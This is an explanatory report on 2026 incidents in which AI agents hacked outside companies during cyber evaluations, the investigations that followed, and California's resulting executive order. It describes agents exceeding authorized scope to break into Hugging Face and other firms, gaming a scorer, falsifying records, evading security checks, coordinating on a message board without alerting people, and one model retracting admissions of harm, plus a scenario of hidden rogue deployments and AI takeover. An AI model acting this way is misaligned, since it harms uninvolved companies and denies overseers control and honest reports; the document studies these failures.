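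AISI discovered the incident much faster than the developers did theirs. On the morning of 28 July, at most three days after the behavior began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the behavior sooner or blocked it. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

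### Google

Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies in May 2026, also in a test by Irregular. The exercise involved a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed passwords to enter one system and used credentials it found in a public repository to enter the other two. Irregular told *The Wall Street Journal*, which first reported the case, that the model was not supposed to be able to get online.

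Gemini's unauthorized access to three companies was a security breach, but Google says the model ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that it had reached a real company. The model reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). If so, Google's case is the mildest of those with known details, but this account of the harm comes from Google itself.

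Google was the slowest of the developers to disclose its case. It learned of the break-ins at the end of July, 8 to 13 weeks after they happened, and confirmed them about seven weeks later, on 18 September, the day Newsom signed his order. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that the company had not considered public disclosure necessary. Google's reason, as Willison quotes it from the *Journal*, was that the model had caused no harm and had stopped on its own.

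Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. The public learned of the case only after journalists found out about it.

### Meta, and a second case at OpenAI

Meta has released the least information. On 5 August the company confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test by Irregular. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) gives the version as 1.1.

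The technology news site The Information, which broke the story, reported that the model had made changes to the victim's internal system. Meta confirmed only that the model had "exploited a security vulnerability". It did not name the victim or explain what the testers had told the model about its surroundings. It also gave no date for the break-in, so the delay before discovery is unknown. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts. Huo (2026) called the company's statement "very brief and vague" in NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

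Irregular told CNN that the cause of Meta's incident was "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta's model was therefore probably also in an exercise that should have been offline.

OpenAI also had a case at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face hack. Irregular notified the company on 29 July, and OpenAI disclosed the case on 4 August. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access. One model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data.

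The incidents are similar enough that models from different developers may have attacked the same victim. At the company it entered, Opus 4.7 found user accounts that looked like traces of earlier test participants, and Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created them. But the accounts could have come from Anthropic's own repeated runs, and none of the companies has named the victims.

### The incidents compared

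Each delay in this table is the time from the event to the day the developer or tester discovered it. For the Hugging Face hack, the delay starts when OpenAI's agents reached the internet. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Delay | Disclosure | Internet access | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face hack: OpenAI research prototype, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8–13 July | 20 July | About 12 days | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | Restricted, but agents got past the controls | Control of production servers; theft of code and credentials; access to five customer datasets |
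| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January | August | 6–8 months | 9 September | Open by mistake; model told it had none | Administrator access to an outside system; exposure of one person's data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | 24 July | Up to 16 weeks | 30 July | Open by mistake; model told it had none | Theft of user data; deletion of a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | 24 July | Up to 16 weeks | 30 July | Open by mistake; model told it had none | Malicious package on 15 machines; access to a security company's database |
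| Anthropic research model | Apparently June | 24 July | 3–8 weeks | 30 July | Open by mistake; model told it had none | Theft of files; remote-control program on a company's system |
| Google Gemini | May | Late July | 8–13 weeks | 18 September | Open by mistake | Access to three companies; no data taken, reportedly |
| Meta Muse Spark | Not disclosed | By 5 August | Unknown | 5 August | Open by mistake | Changes to a company's internal system, reportedly |
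| OpenAI model at Irregular | Not disclosed | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August | Open by mistake; model told it had none | Break-in at one website |
| UK test: Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | 4 August | Switched on deliberately | None found |

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, said she was "taken aback" by the long delays and the lack of real-time monitoring (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). She said this in early August, before Anthropic disclosed the January case, which had the longest delay of all.

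The error at Irregular seems to have lasted about five months, since Opus 4.6 in January and Anthropic's research model, apparently in June, reached the internet by the same route. During that time, Irregular was testing models for several of the world's leading AI developers, and none of them noticed the error.

In September, researchers reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, another public software repository, in May. In October, Anthropic disclosed more activity by its agents on outside websites. *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, reported that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website.

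### Open connections and broken controls

The Hugging Face hack differed from the Irregular cases mainly in how the models got onto the internet. OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get past their sandbox's controls, while the models at Irregular used a connection that was already open. Anthropic stressed this difference in its first account, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) made the same distinction in early August.

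Carefully checking the connections before each test would probably have prevented the break-ins at Irregular, and Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do this. The same check might not have helped OpenAI, which needed stronger isolation, because its controls could have looked sound until an agent found the flaw.

The distinction is less useful for judging which company's models are safer. A model with an open connection has no barrier to break, so the Irregular cases cannot show whether Claude, Gemini or Muse Spark would have broken one. Anthropic searched the records of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox to reach outside systems. It did find models exploiting configuration errors, but none had compromised outside systems.

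OpenAI's models were also involved in all three kinds of incident. They got past the company's own controls in July, attacked a website through the connection Irregular had left open, and misused the internet access AISI had given them.

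## Why did the agents do it, and did they "go rogue"?

The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score on their test. Many had tasks with no solution, and the agents broke into the company mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, but few held back because of this. The Claude models in the Irregular cases mostly explained away the signs that their targets were real or off limits.

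People who accept these facts still disagree about whether the agents "went rogue". Some see an early form of losing control of AI. Others see ordinary cheating on a test, made dangerous by companies that failed to contain the agents. A third group thinks talk of rogue AI distracts from harm AI is already doing.

### How METR investigated

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from METR. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had agreed to the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report.

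The main evidence of the agents' motives is their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out to work out its next step. This reasoning was often blunt, but it is incomplete evidence because a chain of thought does not always include everything that influences a model.

The three investigators could not have read all this in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

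METR found that its AI analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One analyst described an agent's attempt to put malicious code into Hugging Face's private software without making clear that the code was malicious. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it replied that the first might have made it sound too serious, since the agent had approval from the message board.

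The investigators could not question the research prototype because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI had also selected most of the transcripts by searching for contact with the message board, so the investigators could learn little from them about agents that had equally impossible tasks but never found the board.

### A passing score

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into through the weakness named in the task. They did not intend this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited. An agent that worked out its task was impossible could give up or look for a way to cheat, and the agents on the message board looked for ways to cheat.

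Within hours, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could produce the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by an unapproved route. OpenAI ran no such check, and METR believes the agents could have achieved a perfect score by simply submitting the flag.

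The attack on Hugging Face therefore resulted from a mistake about the scoring. Agents that had already seen their own flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their records. They set up large joint projects to swap the practice target for an easier one, interfere with the scoring or change the records. Agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped that records of earlier test runs stored there would show how the scorer worked.

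METR had its AI analysts list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
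| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60 percent of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and roughly 30 percent were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. The two motives are also hard to separate, since an agent could read an earlier attempt for the answer or for hints about scoring.

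Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. The agent that first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server hoped that other agents' logs might contain "novel exploration", and noted that it had a large budget left and could help the others. Another agent sent some of the others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the practice targets, but they found none.

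### What the agents knew

The agents understood that nobody had authorized them to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of the test, but it checked for this only in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts.

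Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers. It left the servers alone but kept using the credentials it had obtained illegitimately.

One agent with access to someone's email credentials considered writing a polite message to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked for permission on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected used the same name on the board as the one that had found working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so it apparently objected to deceiving people but not to hacking.

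METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it, but none looked for a way. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One that had seen a private key exposed in a log asked the board for urgent containment.

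The agents put far more thought into getting past automated checks. They tried to get around security systems at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, and some falsified parts of the records they expected the scorer to read. But according to METR, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The worst cases the investigators found resembled the malicious code mentioned above, which the agent had labeled as temporary diagnostics. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the deception and could not rule out that it had missed or understated stronger examples.

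### How they divided the work

The agents organized themselves on the message board in ways that resemble a workplace. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents that received work often passed parts of it to other agents. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, METR found nine agents whose work could be traced back to this coordinator.

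Agents joined "lanes", named owners for shared tools, and could place a hold on an action or veto it. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically so others could check who wrote them.

Many agents also helped when they had nothing to gain. Some experiments required an agent to end its run early or risk destroying its own practice target, and that agent would then almost certainly fail its own task. Recruiters sought out agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One volunteer reasoned that it "should obey collective". Another hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then concluded that its chances were already close to zero: "Sacrifice rational." METR noticed no free-riding, although agents preferred work that helped with their own tasks.

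The agents often cooperated clumsily. One proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. They overwrote one another's work and confidently predicted events that never happened, and some seem to have crashed their own runs. By 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined.

The prototype's training in teamwork is probably part of the explanation. One researcher suggested to METR that this training might be why agents treated messages from strangers as instructions, but METR did not investigate it. The presence of other agents clearly had an effect. Of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the board before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

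### Why Anthropic's models carried on

In July, Anthropic explained its incidents mainly as a misunderstanding, saying that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in its September assessment, conceding that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic now attributes the attacks to two kinds of misaligned behavior. One is biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic was judging its own models, but this explanation is more critical of them than its earlier one.

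Its most detailed evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package to PyPI. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 percent of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such a sign only three times. It could therefore read the evidence correctly, but failed to do so once it was committed to a plan.

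The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the transcript after changing what it saw. In reruns from just before it committed to uploading the package, the model said the target might be real about 11 percent of the time. With stronger signs of a real system, that rose to 88 percent, but the model still went beyond its sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns, roughly the same as without them.

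The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of reruns.

A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs what it has been told.

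Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. But when it admitted that its actions might cause real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 percent of cases. The two answers cannot both have been honest reports of its beliefs. It also admitted possible harm 27 percent of the time when the question came with a promise that its operators would not read the answer, compared with 13 percent without that promise.

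The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7, which had treated a real company as part of its exercise, went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorized. The internal research model stopped once it realized that its surroundings were real, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic has done only a preliminary examination of the January case, which involved an early Claude Opus 4.6.

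Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Biased reasoning appeared in training records, but it did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated version of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate may be a poor guide to how they would behave on the real internet.

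In these four cases, Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. The UK case was worse, and Anthropic published a separate assessment of it on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) summed up the model's conduct as "severe overreach and dishonesty". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". It then appears to have decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test.

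The UK institute's own researchers reran the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent example. These results make it hard to excuse the attacks by saying the models thought they were playing a game.

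In all these incidents, many of the agents were stuck because their task was impossible, their target had disappeared or they had failed repeatedly. Mythos 5 is a partial exception, since Anthropic thinks uploading a package might have been an intended solution within the simulated exercise. Being stuck does not fully explain the behavior. Only about 1,200 of OpenAI's tens of thousands of agents used the main message board, although many of the others presumably had impossible tasks too. Some may have run out of budget before they found the board.

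### "Rogue" as an early loss of control

Journalists used the phrase "went rogue" freely. TechSpot used it about Anthropic's models, and Dunton (2026) used it about the UK case in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

"Going rogue" can mean that a system broke the limits its operators had set. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did this, many of them knowingly. The phrase can also suggest that a system has developed its own aims and is trying to escape human control, but there is much less evidence for that. In the first sense, the hack was a loss-of-control incident regardless of the agents' motives.

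Cotra, one of the three investigators, made the most alarming assessment in a personal essay a few days after METR's report. She said she was not speaking for her employer or the other investigators. Compared with the cheating on tests that was publicly known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra used this figure to place the incident on a scale from a single agent altering a test file to AI systems seizing control, first of the company that made them and eventually of far more. It is not the probability of a takeover, and she was not predicting one within six months.

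Her argument depends on how quickly the behavior had grown. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to maintain a "rogue deployment", a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company that its staff do not control. She expected the leading models to be able to set one up within about six months, or by roughly the end of February 2027. The agents involved could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. If the company meanwhile handed more of its work to AI, they could come to control how future models are built. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models.

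METR's findings support the first part of this argument. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days on projects that outlasted individual runs, gave up their own prospects for the group, and continued after acknowledging that they were out of bounds. METR found none that tried to alert a person. The later steps are extrapolation, because they require the agents to have a goal that mattered to them beyond the test, and METR did not report one. Cotra herself says the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky", though she thinks they could easily have been if they had worried about human investigators rather than a scorer.

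Other METR staff reached a calmer conclusion about current risk, though for a different company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This fits Cotra's view, because a risk that is low mainly for lack of ability will rise as the models improve.

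Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also called the attack a warning shot. It reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### "Rogue" as a misleading name for cheating

Many technical commentators see the agents' behavior as a large and destructive case of a familiar problem that AI researchers call "reward hacking", in which a model gets a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In their view, the companies made this possible by giving the agents attack skills, broken tasks and a leaky sandbox.

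Willison (2026) called the Hugging Face hack an "accidental cyber-attack" and attributed it to the impossible tasks. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar repeated his earlier judgment that the OpenAI case was "more of a containment story than an attacker story". He argued that the basic security practices of the past three decades still decide the outcome. On the Irregular cases, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stated that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out".

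Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* questions whether models were really escaping on their own, points out that neither company's hacks would have happened without prompting, and raises the possibility that Anthropic's disclosure was partly marketing. The marketing theory is less convincing because Anthropic later concluded that its own models had been reckless and biased.

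This reading best fits the agents' motives, since nearly all their projects were meant to get a score. Their willingness to end their own runs also does not fit well with the popular image of an AI that fights to stay switched on. Their surroundings mattered a great deal too. OpenAI's later experiments suggested that break-ins would have been far rarer in the ordinary ChatGPT setup, and a single well-timed reminder usually stopped Mythos 5.

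But "ordinary test-gaming" understates what the investigators found. Editing a test file harms nobody outside the laboratory, whereas these agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with setting their test, and many of them recognized that this was wrong. Containment failures explain how the agents reached the victims but not why they attacked them, and Anthropic wrote that Claude ought to behave properly when other safeguards fail. McKerchar was also writing at the end of July, before METR had described the cooperation or Anthropic had revised its account.

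Calling the agents rogue can also draw attention away from the companies' own decisions. OpenAI had seen agents using a message board before the hack, and had restarted its tests.

### Present harms

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the subject of the debate rather than to any finding about the hacks. On the day Newsom signed the order, EFF welcomed it as an opportunity for a needed public discussion, but said the most immediate concerns are "not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence" (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026, *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*). Its first example of a present harm was biased automated decision-making, including in employment.

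This is an argument about priorities, so the transcripts cannot disprove it, and some of the findings support it. The agents were far from superintelligent. They misread their own test and spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. The known damage was also limited, whereas an automated hiring system can turn people away every day without attracting news coverage.

But the hacks also caused present harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, and Opus 4.7 read real people's chat histories. A state could require companies to contain their tests without accepting any prediction about superintelligence, and it could still regulate hiring software. The EFF's warning applies more strongly if lawmakers treat the two kinds of regulation as competing for the same time and money.

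### Evidence that could settle the dispute

METR's inquiry did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the hack was part of a wider pattern, or how the behavior arose in training. These questions matter most for choosing between Cotra's reading and the test-gaming one. The table lists evidence that could help.

| Evidence | Would favor early loss of control | Would favor test-gaming |
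|---|---|---|
| The same models given tasks they can solve | They still take over outside systems | They solve the task and leave other systems alone |
| Transcripts from 14–19 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Agents tried to stay in place whatever happened to the test | Agents were still looking for ways to pass |
| An easy way to report a broken task to a person | Agents ignore it or hide what they are doing | Agents report the problem and wait |
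| Records of training | The behavior appears across many kinds of training and survives attempts to remove it | A few faulty training tasks rewarded it, and it fades once they are fixed |

The July transcripts would be especially useful because METR's agreed study period ended on 13 July, and by 19 July agents had more control over OpenAI's systems than at any time METR studied.

Both sides need to consider that a model in a simulated test may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because it has correctly concluded that nobody will be hurt. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behavior as important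 evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that its surroundings are simulated.

Outside investigators would need time and access to answer these questions. METR has called for inquiries that trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause, and it acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, The Decoder reported. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer to this than its six days at OpenAI did, because the agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

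## Which incidents does the order cite, and did they cause it?

The order names no company or incident. One sentence of its preamble mentions attempts by individuals to create bioweapons, AI agents that defeated security measures, and hacking that went undetected for months. The Hugging Face hack fits the second description but not the third, which better fits Anthropic's incidents. The governor's press release does name the Hugging Face attack, and at least one later article confused the two documents.

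The hacks clearly led to the proposal on incident reporting. They were one of several reasons for the rest of the order, and the public alarm of early September probably affected its timing.

### One sentence in fifteen recitals

The order, which the State of California published in full, has fifteen recitals. These are the "whereas" clauses in which a governor gives reasons, and they don't require anyone to do anything. The first ten are about California's economy and Newsom's record on AI, and the incidents appear only in the eleventh.

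In one recital, Newsom writes that "my recent actions occurred against the backdrop of revelations" about AI. The word "backdrop" presents the incidents as context without calling them the reason for anything. The recital just before it is about his signing of SB 813 and AB 1405, so the "recent actions" are, strictly speaking, those two laws and not the order. He links the revelations to the order a little later, where he writes that California should "respond swiftly to the recent developments".

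The table matches each phrase to the closest event that a company or the press had disclosed by 18 September.

| Phrase in the order | Closest match | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" | Anthropic's misuse report of 10 September | Likely, though the wording is stronger than Anthropic's |
| Agents working "collectively" to defeat AI companies' security | Hugging Face hack | Very good |
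| Agents working "independently" to do the same | Single OpenAI agents, or the Claude models tested at Irregular | Uncertain |
| Hacking other companies, "in some instances undetected for months" | Claude Opus 4.6 break-in of January | Good, but other cases also fit |
| "other behavior that raises grave concerns" | Possibly the UK test | Too vague to match |

"Collectively" is the easiest to place. Among the disclosed break-ins, only the Hugging Face hack involved agents working together.

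"Independently" is harder to match to an incident. The Claude models acted alone, but at Irregular they had no AI company's barrier to get past. The OpenAI agent that tried to reach the internet in early May fits the wording better. Newsom might also have meant "without human direction", although the contrast with "collectively" makes that less likely.

The July attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, so "undetected for months" cannot describe it. The January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had disclosed nine days before the signing, fits much better. Newsom wrote "some instances", so he probably had more than one in mind. Other candidates are the Claude Opus 4.7 case and the probing of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in May, though Reuters reported the probing only two days before the signing. Google confirmed its break-ins on the day of the order, probably too late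 for the drafters.

The phrase about hacking might also cover crimes people committed using AI. Anthropic's September misuse report describes criminals who used Claude to steal from companies. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. This is a weaker match because people chose those targets, while the recital is about agents that defeated AI companies' own security.

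Newsom's sentence therefore draws on incidents at two or more companies. It is unclear why he didn't name them. He may have been cautious for legal reasons, since a formal statement by the governor that a particular company's agents had committed a hack could matter in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack in November, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

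### The bioweapon reports

The bioweapon phrase concerns people who misuse AI rather than agents that misbehave. It most likely refers to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published eight days before the order. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance, propaganda and the design of conventional weapons. Biological misuse is one of its seven subjects.

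McPhillips reported in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic had described five biological cases. The users had gotten around Claude's regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their research. Volz reported in *The New York Times* story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that they were scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts involved but did not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries.

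In the best-documented case, a scientist asked Claude in May to help write a grant application for a project that would alter the chikungunya virus to make it more harmful. The virus is spread by mosquitoes and causes fever and severe pain. Such "gain-of-function" research can lead to vaccines as well as to more dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The company was especially worried because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

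The other cases involved bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and venoms and toxins that do not spread between people, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one of them, the researchers had arranged for another AI model to receive requests that Claude rejected. One developer's refusal may therefore achieve little if its competitors are less careful, which is an argument for common rules.

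Anthropic does not claim anyone was building a weapon. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The same experiment can serve medicine or a weapons program, and Anthropic believes sophisticated users rely on this for "plausible deniability". It blocked the work because missing a real weapons project could be far worse than obstructing a legitimate one.

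The order's wording is less careful than Anthropic's. It includes the hedge "apparent", but "attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons" still attributes an aim to these scientists that Anthropic could not establish. "Individuals" is also an odd word for people whose work may have belonged to a military institute. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, saw in it "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which goes beyond Anthropic's conclusion in the other direction. Some of the press also overstated the findings. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", without mentioning the uncertainty.

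Newsom may also have been thinking of other companies, since he wrote of "AI products" in general. *ChatGPT נפל בפח הכי פשוט*, an article from the summer in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, reported that people had asked AI models how to make toxins and biological weapons and sometimes received alarmingly accurate answers. The users' accounts were blocked, but the authorities did not know what had happened. The article would fit the recital, but there is no sign that the governor's staff used it.

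None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. The company considers its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, too weak to have helped a skilled user much with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give that assurance about its current models, and it has restricted the biological questions they will answer.

The bioweapon reports had little visible effect on what the order requires. None of its four proposals deals specifically with misuse, and the one on incident reporting covers only loss of control. An on-site auditor could test whether a model refuses dangerous biological requests, but a kill switch would be poorly suited to a suspicious grant application, because the company can ban the user.

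### What the governor's office said

Newsom's press release is much more direct than the order. It describes the order as "directing actions to address the dangers of recent AI incidents" and mentions "the Hugging Face attack" twice. The attack is the only incident named in the paragraph on why Newsom acted. The summary of the four proposals uses it as the example of a loss-of-control incident that companies should have to report. Both passages name Hugging Face, the victim, but not OpenAI.

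The press release, issued with the order, is good evidence of what the governor's office wanted the public to think about. The office presumably chose the Hugging Face attack because people had heard of it. The release is weaker evidence of what persuaded Newsom, because press releases are written to win support.

Kuang mentions that Newsom gave Politico an interview the day before the signing, but does not report that he named any particular incident.

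### How the press explained the order

Kuang's CalMatters article gives the fullest of several explanations offered by news organizations. She links the order to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and says Newsom had been trying for weeks to respond to them. But she says the immediate reason was growing public alarm about catastrophic harm, such as a bioweapon or a power grid failure. In her account, the hacks mattered largely because they seemed to confirm what AI researchers already feared.

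Including Anthropic, as Kuang does, fits the text of the order better, because an explanation based only on OpenAI doesn't account well for the phrase "undetected for months."

In *Governor Newsom signs executive order for AI 'kill switch'*, for the San Diego television station KGTV, Coffey (2026) instead wrote in her headline that the order came "amid apocalyptic warnings from top companies". The summary below the headline wrongly says that Newsom asked AI researchers to develop a kill switch.

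China Daily's *California governor calls for 'kill switch' for AI models* (2026) reported the order's recital more carefully than most coverage, so readers can tell which words come from the order and which from the newspaper. It quoted the phrase about bioweapons, paraphrased the part about agents, and then introduced Hugging Face separately as one of the most prominent incidents.

CalMatters' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026), an opinion piece that the Santa Monica Daily Press carried on 12 October, confuses the order with the press release announcing it. The piece says Newsom ordered faster audits and a kill switch while "explicitly citing recent AI incidents", including the Hugging Face hack. The order does not cite these incidents. The press release does, and the article links to it, which would explain the mistake.

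The difference matters for deciding what the order covers. The recital and the fourth proposal both refer to more than one incident, and the proposal also refers to more than one developer. An agency that considered only the Hugging Face hack might write a definition limited to agents that break out of a sandbox, which would exclude the break-ins at Irregular.

When Newsom published his proposals in November, Newsweek still linked them to the Hugging Face hack. It described them as a way to reduce the risk of another such incident, and quoted OpenAI calling the hack a "warning shot".

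Curi (2026) treated the order as a move by a likely presidential candidate at a time when Washington was doing little about AI. Her Axios article, *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, written on the day of the signing, did not mention the hacks.

### The fourth proposal

The strongest evidence that the hacks shaped the order is in paragraph 3(d), where Newsom asks for a definition of critical safety incidents "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". This is the operative text's only reference to actual events. He could not have written it before the summer, because there would have been no incidents for the new definition to cover.

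The other parts of the order draw on earlier proposals rather than on the hacks. The Legislature had already passed both audit laws, and the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 included a kill switch. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran also introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in Congress. According to China Daily, their bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The hacks may have made Newsom more willing to take up these ideas.

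### Ten days in September

Newsom signed the order more than eight weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. Much happened in between, especially in the ten days before he signed.

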